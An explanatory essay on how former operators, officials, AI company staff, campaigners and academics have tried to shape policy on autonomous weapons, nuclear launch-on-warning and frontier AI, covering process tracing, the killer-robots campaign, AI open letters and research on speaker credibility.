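# How Insiders and Outside Critics Shape Policy on Autonomous Weapons, Nuclear Command and Frontier AI

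## Insiders, outsiders and the officials who decide

Governments make the rules for dangerous technologies, but the push for new rules often comes from elsewhere. It comes both from people who have worked with the technology, such as missile launch officers, Pentagon officials and engineers at AI companies, and from campaigners, lawyers and academics who have not. Both groups have tried to change policy on autonomous weapons, nuclear command and the most advanced AI, and in each field they have had to convince a different set of officials.

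One long-running nuclear dispute concerns launch-on-warning, which means firing nuclear missiles on sensor evidence of an incoming attack, before any warhead lands. Officials also use the term launch-under-attack. According to the National Security Archive (2019), a non-governmental group that obtains and publishes declassified records, the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the most senior US military officers, defined the two terms identically during the Cold War.

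An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. This is close to the US military's definition. States have not agreed on an international one, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), a short briefing for members of Congress. The US definition depends on who picks the target, regardless of how sophisticated the weapon is. A guided missile that steers itself to a target a soldier has chosen is therefore only semi-autonomous. The Pentagon puts weapons that an operator can watch and halt in a separate, human-supervised class.

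A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, so the label passes to newer models as companies release them.

### Who counts as an insider

An insider is someone who operates, builds or officially oversees the technology, or has done so. An outside critic is a person or organisation that presses for policy without that experience. These definitions don't depend on opinions about the technology, and many insiders defend it. Harold Brown, a former Secretary of the Air Force, argued in 1970 that launch-on-warning would make a Soviet strike on American missile fields risky and unattractive. Later, as President Carter's defence secretary, he backed a launch-under-attack option in the nuclear war plan.

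Serving officials have the closest access to a decision. In 1979 William Odom, an Army lieutenant colonel on Carter's White House national security staff, wrote a memorandum urging the administration to cancel the option Brown had backed, but the option stayed. Former operators have left the chain of command but know the work firsthand. Bruce Blair was a Minuteman launch officer from 1972 to 1974 and recalled practising launch-on-warning "a hundred times". He later became what the National Security Archive calls launch-on-warning's most persistent and well-informed critic.

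In the AI industry, the insiders are mostly company staff, and what they know and risk depends on whether they still work there. Current employees can see what the company is doing now but may lose their jobs for talking about it. Former employees have less to lose at work, though confidentiality agreements may still apply, and their knowledge of the company dates from when they left. Company heads are a separate type because they can change the product themselves and have access to ministers. That access can also contribute to capture, in which public policy steadily shifts towards the interests of the industry it should govern.

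The most organised outsiders are campaign coalitions, alliances of groups with a common demand. The main one on autonomous weapons is Stop Killer Robots, which wants a treaty. It tracks governments' positions, and in November 2026 it counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one. Academics usually work alone or in small teams and contribute research rather than strength of numbers. Some know the engineering better than the officials they advise, which is one reason governments hire them.

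People move between outside roles and government. Jerome Wiesner, a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, briefed President Eisenhower on missile warning in 1959 as a member of a scientific advisory committee, and by 1961 was President Kennedy's science adviser. Fred Iklé ran the US arms control agency in the 1970s, attacked launch-under-attack in the *Washington Post* as a private citizen, and then joined the Reagan administration. Others have left government and continued to comment on policies they worked on. Paul Scharre led the Pentagon working group that drafted the first US directive on autonomous weapons, in 2012. When he explained the revised version in *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy* (Scharre 2023), he was at a think tank, the Center for a New American Security. Michael Horowitz, whose job at the Pentagon in 2022 was to update that directive, has since discussed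 it with reporters as a former official, for instance in NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*.

Because people move between these roles, the label "insider" or "outsider" applies to a person at a particular date. Someone who has been an insider on a technology remains one on that technology, because they keep their knowledge after they leave. But someone who spends ten years as an outside critic and then takes office was an outsider for those ten years, and any success from that time counts as a success for outside criticism.

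The International Committee of the Red Cross is one of three cases that fit the definitions badly. It counts as an outside critic because it has never run a weapons programme, and its demands overlap heavily with those of the campaigners, who also want binding rules on autonomous weapons. The Red Cross asks that these rules preserve "meaningful human control", meaning that a person keeps real control over each attack. Yet states gave it a formal role under the Geneva Conventions, and diplomats treat it more as a guardian of the laws of war than as a lobby. That standing may do more than its arguments to get it a hearing, and a campaign coalition could not count on the same reception.

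An AI company's chief executive is an insider on frontier AI but may not be one in a neighbouring field. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) reports that in early 2026 the AI company Anthropic refused contract changes that would have removed safeguards against using its models in fully autonomous weapons and for domestic mass surveillance. President Trump responded on 27 February by ordering federal agencies to stop using the company's technology, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026). Anthropic's leaders are insiders on the reliability of their models, whose failures they know better than almost anyone. But they have not commanded troops or fielded a weapon, so they are closer to well-informed outsiders with a commercial stake when they discuss how armies should fight.

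Employees who resign are still insiders, but their knowledge becomes outdated, faster in some fields than in others. A former missile officer could describe launch drills years later and still be broadly right, while an engineer who left an AI company eighteen months ago may never have used the models it now sells.

### Who decides

The decision to fire nuclear weapons is separate from the decision about how ready the forces should be to fire. In the United States, the president alone authorises the use of nuclear weapons. The Congressional Research Service explains that military leaders advise the president and must then pass on the order, and that neither they nor Congress can overrule it. General Mark Milley, while chairman of the Joint Chiefs, told Congress that the chairman is in the chain of communication for a launch but not in the chain of command. Officers need not carry out an illegal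 order, but doubts about legality are more likely to lead to consultation and a changed order than to a refusal. Some analysts estimate that the president would have less than ten minutes to absorb a warning of attack, review the options and choose.

Nobody lobbies a president during the minutes available for a launch decision, so critics target the standing plans that create the time pressure. The president and the Defense Department decide those plans together, so persuading the president alone may not be enough. A president can set policy on paper. A directive that President Reagan signed stated that the United States would not rely on launch-on-warning irrevocably, but would leave Soviet planners unsure of how it would respond. Changing the forces themselves has proved harder. George W. Bush said as a candidate that the high alert level might create unacceptable risk, and Barack Obama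 called for a smaller role for launch-under-attack. Neither changed the quick-launch posture, and the National Security Archive suggests that they may have wished to avoid a fight with the Pentagon.

Congress has a smaller part. It authorises and funds the work of negotiating and verifying agreements, and the Senate considers whether to consent to treaties, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026). Members have also introduced bills to restrict the first use of nuclear weapons. These arrangements are specific to the United States, and outsiders know far less about those of other nuclear-armed states.

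Decisions about autonomous weapons are made both nationally and internationally. In the United States, the main text is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, whose current version dates from 2023. It requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, but it does not ban autonomous weapons. Systems subject to its senior review need approval from three top officials before formal development, and from three again before the military fields them. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the review for urgent military need.

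A department can rewrite its own directive, so the text can change quickly in either direction. On 5 June 2026 Trump signed a memorandum telling the Pentagon to rewrite its directive. Until then Congress had mostly asked to be kept informed. It requires notice of changes to the directive and of any waiver, and a yearly report on approvals and deployments through 2029. Five days after the memorandum, the Senate Armed Services Committee finished a draft defence bill that would write the existing review process into law and spell out what human judgment involves, including a means for operators to intervene or shut the weapon down. Liang notes that the House committee's version gives less detail and defers more to the Pentagon. Campaigners in Washington in 2026 therefore had at least three groups of officials to lobby, and one group could undo what another had granted.

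Governments discuss autonomous weapons in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), which has 128 member states and decides by consensus. Its review conference in November 2026 gave a group of government experts two more years to draft an instrument, but it did not open treaty negotiations and put off deciding whether the text will be binding (Jurist, *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons*, 2026).

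Frontier AI has no comparable treaty body and no single responsible department. In the United States, state legislatures pass AI bills and governors sign or veto them, while Congress could set national rules. The White House acts by executive order. In an order signed on 2 June 2026, Trump asked companies to submit frontier models for government review 30 days before full public release, according to NTD's *Trump Issues Memo to Accelerate AI Use for National Security*. Compliance is voluntary, so the company that built each model still makes the final decision about it. Company heads therefore make decisions as well as trying to influence other decision-makers, which has no real parallel in the nuclear field.

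### How to tell influence from coincidence

If a government adopts a rule that a group asked for, that does not show the group caused the decision. The government may have planned the rule already, or acted for a reason the group never raised.

Political scientists have tried for decades to measure the influence of lobbying. Dür (2008), in *Measuring Interest Group Influence in the EU*, sorted their methods into three approaches and found shortcomings in all of them. One approach is to ask participants and observers who mattered (attributed influence), but their answers may reflect reputation. Another is to compare the outcome with what each group wanted (preference attainment). This is comparatively easy to do, but a lucky group scores as well as a powerful one. *Structural lobbying power* (2026) addresses this weakness with a survey of interest group leaders in eight European polities during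 the Covid-19 pandemic, which includes organisations that hardly lobby at all. If groups can get what they want without lobbying, a group's success does not prove that its lobbying worked.

The remaining approach is process tracing, which tests a causal claim by following documents and dates from the pressure to the decision. It consists of the same three checks for insiders and outside critics.

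**The order of events.** Pressure must come before the decision it supposedly caused. The relevant date is when officials settled the matter, which can be months before the announcement, so early drafts are worth finding. This is a hoop test, a term that Collier's *Understanding Process Tracing* (2011) helped to make standard. Failing the test rules a claim out, but passing doesn't confirm it, since other claims may also fit the dates.

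When tracing influence on policy, the closest thing to a smoking gun is a memorandum in which an official adopts a rule because of a particular group's evidence. BetterEvaluation, a guide for people who assess public programmes, describes such evidence as strong support for an explanation, and adds that its absence weakens the explanation without ruling it out. Reasons written down at the time count for more than reasons recalled after the outcome is known.

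Even then the written reason may be incomplete. In August 1962 Robert McNamara, Kennedy's defence secretary, turned down an Air Force plan to deploy satellites that would have given earlier warning of a missile attack. He argued that they cost too much and duplicated other systems, and that hardened silos had made early warning less important. But a witness to a meeting with the general who wanted the satellites later recalled McNamara declaring furiously that the United States would never launch on warning while he and Kennedy were in office. That view would have given him another reason to reject the satellites. It is hard to say whether it affected the decision, since the evidence for it is a recollection and the budget argument was sufficient on its own.

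Estimating what would probably have happened without the pressure takes the most judgment, because nobody can observe it. It helps to look for other influences that already favored the same decision, and for a similar government that faced the same problem without the same pressure. If that government made the same choice, the pressure probably mattered less than it seemed.

The evidence for any of these can be thin. Mahoney, who writes on process tracing, points out that when the facts behind a hoop test or a smoking gun are in doubt, the evidence becomes a straw in the wind, which favours one explanation without proving it. Often the record supports only the conclusion that a group hastened a decision or shaped its wording.

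An invented case shows how the checks work. A defence ministry owns an armed drone that can pick its own targets. In February its lawyers circulate a draft rule that would let commanders decide whether a human must confirm each strike. In March a coalition of charities launches a petition to make confirmation compulsory. In May an engineer who built the targeting software warns the minister in a private memo that the software mistakes ambulances for troop carriers in heavy dust. In June the ministry makes confirmation compulsory in the draft. It publishes the rule in September, and the coalition declares victory.

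The petition did not start the ministry thinking about human confirmation, because the lawyers' draft came a month earlier. Either the petition or the engineer's memo could have turned confirmation from an option into a requirement, since both came before June. The minutes of the June meeting mention the ambulances but not the petition, which favours the engineer, though a minister might not want to record having given way to a petition. A neighbouring country that bought the same drone had no petition, but its minister received the same memo and it also made confirmation compulsory that summer. The engineer very probably caused the change. The coalition got everything it asked for, but nothing in the record shows that its petition made a difference.

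## How outside campaigns put a danger on the agenda

Agenda-setting means making officials treat an issue as one they have to deal with. When the pressure comes from outside government, usually someone names the danger, a large organisation adopts it as a cause, and officials then get a forum to discuss it and a demand to answer. Autonomous weapons went through these steps between 2007 and 2014, and the political scientists who traced the sequence disagree about who drove it.

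### Warnings that nobody took up

Noel Sharkey, a roboticist at the University of Sheffield with no experience of campaigning, began calling in 2007 for a global code of conduct on autonomous weapons. Two years later he founded the International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC) with the physicist Jürgen Altmann and the philosophers Peter Asaro and Robert Sparrow. ICRAC's *Mission Statement* (2009) urged governments to start discussing arms control for military robots, including a ban on armed machines that decide for themselves to kill. Altmann, Asaro and Sharkey (2013) recall that the committee also made early proposals to ban nuclear-armed unmanned systems and robot weapons in space, and that a 2010 workshop in Berlin brought in a much larger group.

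Few people listened to Sharkey. A mocking article in The Register (2010), a British technology news site, remarked that nobody serious had paid him any attention, which was roughly accurate. *Targeting Lethal Weapons* (Eilstrup-Sangiovanni and Breen, 2019), a study of six disarmament campaigns, reports that Human Rights Watch and the Red Cross both turned the issue down at first because it sounded like science fiction. Richard Moyes, a campaigner against cluster bombs, wanted to work on autonomous weapons in 2008 but found little support inside his own organisation. As late as spring 2011, no non-governmental organisation had autonomous weapons formally on its agenda.

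Support for the campaign against autonomous weapons was hard to win. Landmine campaigners could count amputees and publish their photographs, while autonomous weapons had no victims yet. Canada had led the effort on landmines, but no government offered to lead this one. Some people in the humanitarian field thought robots might harm fewer civilians because they would make fewer errors than humans.

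### The organisations that choose the causes

*Vetting the Advocacy Agenda* (Carpenter, 2011) compared two weapons that treaties had restricted, landmines and blinding lasers, with two that campaigners had largely left alone, depleted uranium and autonomous weapons. Experts had raised the alarm about all four. Charli Carpenter, a political scientist at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, argued that the difference was whether a few highly connected organisations decided to take up the cause.

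Carpenter named two such gatekeepers in disarmament, the Red Cross and Human Rights Watch. Once one of them commits staff and money to an issue, smaller groups follow. If neither does, the issue tends to stay small no matter how many specialists care about it. Carpenter's survey of the disarmament community found that autonomous weapons had no salience in 2009, two years after Sharkey's first appeals.

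In November 2012 one of the gatekeepers, Human Rights Watch, called for a treaty banning the development, production and use of fully autonomous weapons. Its 50-page report *Losing Humanity* (2012), written with a Harvard law clinic, argued that a robot could not tell a frightened civilian from a threatening fighter, because that takes an understanding of human intentions, and that nobody could fairly be punished for a robot's crimes. To show that the danger was real, it quoted the military's own plans, including a US roadmap for ground robots that gave full autonomy as the ultimate goal. In a Human Rights Watch (2012) press release, Steve Goose, who ran the organisation's arms division, called for action before killer robots passed "from science fiction to feasibility".

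The reaction was very different from the one Sharkey had received. Michael Schmitt (2013), head of the international law department at the US Naval War College, published a detailed legal reply within months. In *The Politics of Advocacy* (World Politics Review), Carpenter counts nine well-known organisations on the new campaign's steering committee within a month of the report, and 30 groups at a London conference before the public launch in April 2013.

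Eilstrup-Sangiovanni and Breen accept that some organisations matter more than others, but they doubt that the powerful ones led the change. Carpenter had traced it to a September 2011 speech on autonomous weapons by Jakob Kellenberger, president of the Red Cross. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni and Breen reread the speech and found little alarm in it. Kellenberger had pointed out that nobody had yet turned autonomous systems into weapons, and had asked the audience to consider that such weapons might cause fewer civilian casualties.

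They also reconstructed what happened inside Human Rights Watch. Autonomous weapons appeared in a planning memo in October 2011, and Mary Wareham, who went on to coordinate the campaign, told them that colleagues passed the memo around for about a year "with no particular urgency". On 5 March 2012 a small British group called Article 36 became the first non-governmental organisation to call publicly for a ban. Moyes had co-founded it the year before with Thomas Nash, another veteran of the cluster bomb campaign. Human Rights Watch began work on its report soon afterwards. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni and Breen conclude that it hurried to keep others from defining the issue.

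That would also help explain the demand for a ban. Regulating autonomy would have drawn campaigners into technical arguments about software and degrees of human supervision, which were ICRAC's specialty. The landmine veterans knew how to campaign for a ban, and seven of the eight groups on the first steering committee had worked closely on landmines or had leaders who had. Many of them also had time to spare, because the treaty against cluster bombs had come into force in August 2010. But Eilstrup-Sangiovanni and Breen overstate the contrast with ICRAC, whose 2009 statement had already proposed discussing a ban.

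The dates don't settle the dispute. Article 36 went public before Human Rights Watch did, so it could have spurred the larger group on, but the memo shows that Human Rights Watch was considering the subject five months earlier. The idea that it rushed to keep control rests largely on interviews with campaigners in 2016 and 2017. Carpenter's account fits the sudden rise in membership. But seven groups agreed to form the coalition in New York on 17 November 2012, two days before the report came out, so they can't have joined because of its findings. (The campaign's own history puts the founding in October.) They probably joined because Human Rights Watch was involved and they knew its staff from earlier campaigns. In either version, five years of expert warnings achieved little until professional campaigners took up the issue.

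### A forum in Geneva

The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots began on 23 April 2013, when a human-shaped robot handed out stickers near the British Parliament. Governments first discussed autonomous weapons at the UN Human Rights Council the following month, and the CCW held its first meeting on them in May 2014. Sharkey (2014) announced in *ICRAC celebrates successful fulfillment of its 2009 mission* that the committee had achieved its first aim, an international discussion of arms control for robots.

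The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots probably deserves much of the credit for the forum, because it followed so soon after the campaign's launch and governments had discussed the weapons together so little before. But its *Campaigner's Kit*, a handbook for supporters, asserts that governments "never take action without pressure from civil society". The Pentagon's first directive on autonomous weapons is a counterexample. It is dated 21 November 2012, two days after the Human Rights Watch report, so officials must have drafted it before they could have read the report.

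### From a ban to "meaningful human control"

By November 2018 only 28 governments had called for a ban on autonomous weapons, and 26 of those had ties to the Non-Aligned Movement, a group of mostly developing countries. Many of them worried less about the laws of war than about falling further behind richer countries' armies. Britain had rejected a ban in March 2013, when a Foreign Office minister told Parliament that existing law was sufficient.

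But that same month Lord Astor of Hever, a British defence minister, promised the House of Lords that weapons "will always be under human control". Article 36's *Killer Robots*, a paper published in April 2013, welcomed the promise but contrasted it with a 2011 Ministry of Defence doctrine note. The note had described letting an unmanned aircraft fire on the basis of its own sensors as "only a small technical step", and as legal provided that the system could apply the laws of war. Article 36 asked the government to resolve the contradiction by defining what human control required.

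The group's own answer was "meaningful human control over individual attacks". An operator would need enough information about the target, the surrounding area and the weapon's likely effects. A person would have to take a positive step to start the attack, and those responsible would have to answer for the outcome. Setting the limits of a mission in advance would not be enough. Ministers could refuse a ban on weapons they said they had no plans to build, but they would find it harder to refuse to explain their own promise.

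The phrase "meaningful human control" was deliberately open-ended. Roff and Moyes (2021) describe "meaningful" mainly as a sign that all sides still need to define the concept together. Officials could therefore endorse it without first agreeing which weapons counted as autonomous, or giving up any weapon they already had. By April 2016 Human Rights Watch (2016) saw emerging agreement among CCW states that meaningful human control should be a central point of discussion. The campaign also adopted the wording. Its handbook describes keeping such control as "the positive way of framing" the campaign's goal, and Human Rights Watch has treated a requirement for it as equivalent to a ban.

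Governments could interpret "meaningful human control" in other ways. Moyes (2016) acknowledged in *Key elements of meaningful human control* that different actors were using the phrase differently. UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, noticed that people often left off "over individual attacks", which made it unclear what a human was supposed to control. For example, an officer who gives an armed drone a search area in the morning and reads its report in the evening controls the weapon in some sense, but has no say over each strike.

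The Pentagon kept its own formula of "appropriate" human judgment, but its 2012 directive left "appropriate" undefined, as Sauer notes in *Stopping Killer Robots*. Critics also find the campaigners' phrase, "meaningful human control", vague. According to *Moving Beyond Semantics on Autonomous Weapons*, nobody knows what it means in practice, and debates about it tend to ignore how armed forces operate. By 2020 the campaign reported widespread agreement on keeping some form of human control, while only 30 states backed a ban. Human control had much wider appeal than a ban, partly because it committed governments to much less.

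### Open letters and protests on frontier AI

To bring frontier AI to officials' attention, organisers published brief statements signed by well-known people, without waiting for a large campaign group to adopt the cause. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from powerful technologies, had already tried this in 2015 with a letter against autonomous weapons. The organisers of the AI statements did not sort signatories by employer, so any figure for the share of insiders would be guesswork, but the lists differ enough for a rough comparison.

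The institute published its best-known letter on 22 March 2023. The letter asked AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months, and asked governments to impose a moratorium if the companies refused. More than 30,000 people eventually signed. Most were outsiders, including academic computer scientists such as Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. A few researchers from the AI company DeepMind signed, but the heads of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic did not. Elon Musk, who had co-founded OpenAI, also signed. His signature was weak evidence that he would sacrifice anything for a pause, because he had registered a new AI company, xAI, earlier that month.

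No government ordered a pause, and the leading companies did not announce one. The clearest official response was a public reply on 17 April from twelve members of the European Parliament, including the two steering the EU's AI Act. They promised rules for the most powerful general-purpose models and called for an international summit. The reply proves that the letter got their attention, but it is much weaker evidence that the letter changed the law. EU governments had already added general-purpose AI to their version of the act in December 2022, and the popularity of ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, was also pushing legislators to regulate it.

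On 30 May 2023, the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. It proposed no policy, which made it easier for companies to support. Insiders were far more prominent among the signatories than in March. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic all signed, as did many of their employees. So did Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks who had just left Google and wanted to speak freely about the risks.

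Rishi Sunak, the British prime minister, said that his government was looking at the statement very carefully. Eight days after its publication, Britain announced an international summit on AI safety, which took place at Bletchley Park that November. In September Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, read the sentence aloud in her annual address to the European Parliament. Her speech is the strongest evidence of influence for any of the AI statements, though it shows only that she adopted the wording. The summit is harder to attribute to the statement, because Sunak had met Altman, Hassabis and Amodei on 24 May, before the statement came out, and the official account of that meeting already mentioned existential threats. Their access to him could alone explain his interest.

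On 22 October 2025 the Future of Life Institute went much further, calling for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that would outperform people at essentially all mental tasks. The ban would last until there was broad scientific consensus that such a system could be built safely and controllably, and strong public support for building it. The signatories were politically mixed and included Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Trump, and Susan Rice, who had served in the Obama and Biden administrations. Hinton and Bengio also signed, but the heads of the leading AI companies did not. The White House did not take up the proposal, and seven weeks after the call Trump signed an order directing federal officials to challenge state AI laws. In July 2026 AI company employees organised a letter of their own.

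Protest groups with far fewer famous supporters have made similar demands. Joep Meindertsma, a Dutch software entrepreneur, founded PauseAI in 2023 to press for a treaty halting the training of the most powerful systems until developers can show that they are safe. Stop AI, an American group, wants a permanent ban on systems that match or exceed human abilities, and its members have blocked the entrance to OpenAI's offices. Both groups consist mainly of outsiders. PauseAI's most concrete success with politicians came in Britain in August 2025, when about 60 parliamentarians signed its letter accusing Google DeepMind of breaking a safety pledge. The letter addressed only one company's conduct, which made it much easier for a politician to support than a worldwide halt.

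### Whether alarming language backfires

Many people have complained that campaigners exaggerate. Solovyeva and Hynek (2023), in *When stigmatization does not work*, used this complaint to explain why the campaign against autonomous weapons had not won a treaty after ten years. Presenting an issue as a threat to survival can justify emergency measures, but they think campaigners can make a problem look more urgent than an expert debate would support, which they call over-securitization.

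They describe two ways this happened. As the campaign brought in more kinds of supporters, technical knowledge mixed with advocacy and became more emotional and less consistent. Campaigners also tied autonomous weapons to dangers people already feared, from landmines to the machines in the *Terminator* films. The resulting picture did not match the weapons armies were developing, most of which followed fixed scripts in narrow settings, often with an operator watching. States developing such weapons could exploit this mismatch. In 2018 Russia proposed defining fully autonomous weapons as those that work without any operator involvement, which would exclude most of the weapons being developed. Bode and Huelss make the related criticism that the futuristic framing hides the gradual spread of autonomy through weapons already in service.

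The campaigners had practical reasons for their choice of words. Laura Boillot of Article 36 told Eilstrup-Sangiovanni and Breen that earlier campaigns had relied on the victims' perspective, which was impossible with weapons that nobody had used. A frightening name partly made up for the lack of victims. (Wareham credits Jody Williams, who led the landmine campaign, with coining "killer robots", but Sparrow had published an article with that title in 2007.) Article 36 also argued that a legal ban stigmatises a weapon, which makes even states that stay outside the treaty less likely to build it. In its handbook, the campaign tells supporters that political leaders respond to media interest and visible public concern. Solovyeva and Hynek share the campaign's ethical goals and concede that a simple, alarming message was perhaps its only hope of a quick ban.

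Their explanation for the missing treaty is still doubtful. Russia, Israel and the United States have all opposed negotiating a ban, and any one of them can block it in the CCW, so a campaign with drier language would have faced the same vetoes. The milder demand for meaningful human control dates from 2013 and hasn't produced a treaty either. The campaign also didn't create the association with science fiction, which Human Rights Watch and the Red Cross had already given as their reason for staying away.

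The AI statements don't support a general rule against alarm. The European legislators who answered the pause letter thought parts of it were alarmist, but agreed that powerful AI needed serious political attention. The statement on extinction used the most frightening language of the three and got the warmest reception from governments. Its signatories included the heads of the leading AI companies, and it asked governments for nothing specific, so its wording may have had little to do with its success. Experiments that vary the message and the messenger separately are a better guide to what persuades people.

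## Who is believed and which arguments persuade

People judge a warning partly by who gives it. Psychologists usually split a speaker's credibility into expertise (whether the speaker is in a position to know) and trustworthiness (whether the speaker would tell the truth). A missile officer or an AI engineer has expertise almost automatically, while an outside critic has to build it, often by publishing research or hiring people who once worked on the technology. Both find it hard to win trust, because listeners may suspect an insider of protecting an employer and a campaigner of needing a cause.

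Hovland and Weiss (1951), in *The Influence of Source Credibility on Communication Effectiveness*, gave students the same articles attributed to different sources. One article asked whether anyone could yet build an atomic-powered submarine. Some students saw it attributed to J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had run the laboratory that built the first atomic bomb, and others to *Pravda*, the Soviet Communist Party's newspaper. Across all topics, a net 23% or so of students moved towards the article's view when they trusted the source, against about 7% when they did not. Four weeks later the gap had closed, because students remembered the argument but no longer connected it with its source. A trusted source may therefore help a warning most in its first few weeks.

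### Arguing against one's own interest

Listeners who know what a speaker stands to gain can take that into account. Elaine Walster, Elliot Aronson and Darcy Abrahams tested this in 1966 with a newspaper interview about the criminal courts. Some versions quoted a respected public official, and others quoted an invented drug smuggler, Joe "The Shoulder" Napolitano, who was serving a long sentence. When Napolitano called for more lenient courts, readers moved slightly the other way, but when he called for tougher courts, he was as persuasive as the official.

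In a 1978 study by Alice Eagly, Wendy Wood and Shelly Chaiken, participants read a politician's speech about a company that was polluting a river, after learning about the speaker's background or audience. They expected a speaker with business ties, or one facing a business audience, to go easy on the company. When the speaker took the environmental side anyway, participants thought the speech less biased and agreed with it more.

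Eagly and her colleagues distinguished two biases that a listener may suspect in a speaker. Knowledge bias means that the speaker's background has given them a one-sided view of the facts. Reporting bias means that the speaker knows the facts but shades them to please someone. Listeners may suspect both in an engineer at an AI company, since colleagues may share the same blind spots and the employer would prefer silence. But both biases push the engineer towards reassurance, so listeners cannot attribute a warning to either, whereas they can plausibly attribute a career campaigner's warning to bias even when the campaigner is right.

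Both experiments used invented speakers, and participants met each of them once. Real insiders have opponents who will accuse them of other motives, such as a grudge or a book contract.

### How much a warning should change a listener's mind

A costly signal is a statement or act that people believe because making a false one would leave the sender much worse off.

Suppose a listener thinks a new technology has a 10% chance of being seriously dangerous, and an activist warns about 95% of dangerous technologies and 80% of safe ones. Out of 1,000 such technologies, the activist would correctly warn about 95 of the 100 dangerous ones and raise false alarms about 720 of the 900 safe ones. Only 95 of the 815 warnings would be right, so a warning raises the listener's estimate only from 10% to about 12%.

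An insider has to give up money to warn, so most insiders keep quiet even when they see a danger. If 100 technologies are dangerous and 900 are safe, and insiders warn against 20% of the dangerous ones and 2% of the safe ones, they give 20 justified warnings and 18 false alarms. A warning therefore raises the listener's estimate of the chance that a technology is dangerous from 10% to 20 in 38, or about 53%.

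By Bayes' theorem, the odds of danger after a warning are the odds before it, multiplied by how many times more often the speaker warns when the danger is real than when it is not. The starting odds here are 1 to 9. The activist's multiplier is 95/80, or about 1.2, and the insider's is 20/2, or 10. The insider's warning is therefore much stronger evidence of danger, although insiders fail to warn of four dangers out of five.

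If the employer hires people who were already worried about the technology, more of them, say 10%, will give up money to warn about a harmless product. False alarms then rise from 18 to 90, the multiplier falls to 2, and the estimate after a warning falls to 20 in 110, or about 18%.

| Speaker | Warns if the danger is real | Warns if there is no danger | Chance of danger after a warning | Chance of danger after silence |
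|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activist | 95% | 80% | 12% | 3% |
| Insider who gives up money | 20% | 2% | 53% | 8% |
| Insider at a firm that hires worried people | 20% | 10% | 18% | 9% |

The last column shows that a lack of complaints from a company's or ministry's own staff is weak evidence that a technology is safe. Most insiders would have stayed quiet in any case. It is much better evidence of safety when an activist who objects to nearly everything does not object to the technology.

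Hiring worried people is a bigger problem in frontier AI than in the nuclear field. Several leading AI companies grew out of concern about the dangers of AI and still recruit people who share it. The US Air Force did not pick its missile crews for their doubts about nuclear war. On these numbers, a warning from a former launch officer such as Bruce Blair should count for more than one from an AI safety researcher who gave up as much to speak. However, worried people may also notice real dangers that others miss. If they spoke up about 50% of the dangerous technologies, a warning would raise the estimated chance of danger to 36%.

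Making a personal sacrifice to speak out is evidence of sincerity, but sincere people can be wrong. An engineer who has misread the test results sacrifices as much by speaking out as one who has read them correctly. The sacrifice may also be smaller than it looks if a campaign group or a rival company offers the speaker a job.

Several speakers are much stronger evidence than one only if they reached their views separately. Two independent insiders, each multiplying the odds by 10, would raise the estimate from 10% to about 92%. Two colleagues who had read the same alarming memo would raise it by much less. For the same reason, a letter signed by many employees of one company may be weaker evidence than the number of signatures suggests.

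Chief executives are hard to fit into this scheme. When they call their own technology a threat to humanity, they seem to argue against their own interests, but the warning also makes their products sound powerful, and new rules may burden smaller rivals more. Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei lost little by signing the 2023 statement on extinction. Anthropic lost federal customers by refusing in 2026 to drop its limits on military use, so that refusal is better evidence of what its leaders believe.

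### Officers and scientists who take sides

Experiments on military advice measure how much an insider's opinion influences the public, though no general in them gives up a salary. Golby, Feaver and Dropp (2018), in *Elite Military Cues and Public Opinion About the Use of Military Force*, ran a series of survey experiments with nearly 12,000 completed interviews from national samples. Some respondents learned what senior military leaders thought of a proposed intervention abroad, and others did not. The generals' opposition increased public opposition, while their endorsement increased support by a smaller amount. An earlier report by the same researchers, *Listening to the Generals* (2013), put the effects at about seven and three percentage points respectively.

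Research on self-interest would predict this difference if people assume that generals like military action. But bad news often weighs more than good news whoever delivers it, which could also explain the difference. Golby and colleagues also found that the officers' views worked mainly by changing whether a mission seemed legitimate, and less by changing whether it seemed likely to succeed. That is odd if the public listens to generals for their expertise, since officers know more about how to win a war than about whether it is justified.

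People may instead feel that those who carry out a policy deserve a say in it. *Do soldiers get a say?*, a study in France, Israel, Britain and the United States, found that people's support for a military operation depended significantly on whether they believed the soldiers favoured it. Respondents thought willing soldiers fought better and disliked sending unwilling ones into danger. The same feeling might help a missile officer's case, but it probably would not help an AI engineer's, because engineers face no more danger than anyone else.

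Political loyalties limit how far an insider's credentials persuade. *Mapping the Boundaries of Elite Cues* (Guisinger and Saunders, 2016) compared messages across a range of international issues. On some issues, any message could shift opinion, even one backed by unnamed experts or by experts from the other side. On others, people responded only to messages from a political party. An insider's credentials therefore matter most before the parties have taken positions.

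Insiders who go public also risk losing the neutrality that made people listen. In the summer of 2014, John Kotcher and colleagues at George Mason University tested this risk for climate scientists. More than 1,200 American adults read the biography of a fictional scientist, Dr. Dave Wilson, and one of six versions of a Facebook post, which ranged from reporting a finding to demanding a particular policy (described by a co-author in The Conversation's *Can March for Science participants advocate without losing the public's trust?*). According to ScienceBlog's *Public may be more accepting of advocacy by climate scientists*, neither Wilson's credibility nor that of other scientists suffered, except when the post called for more nuclear power stations.

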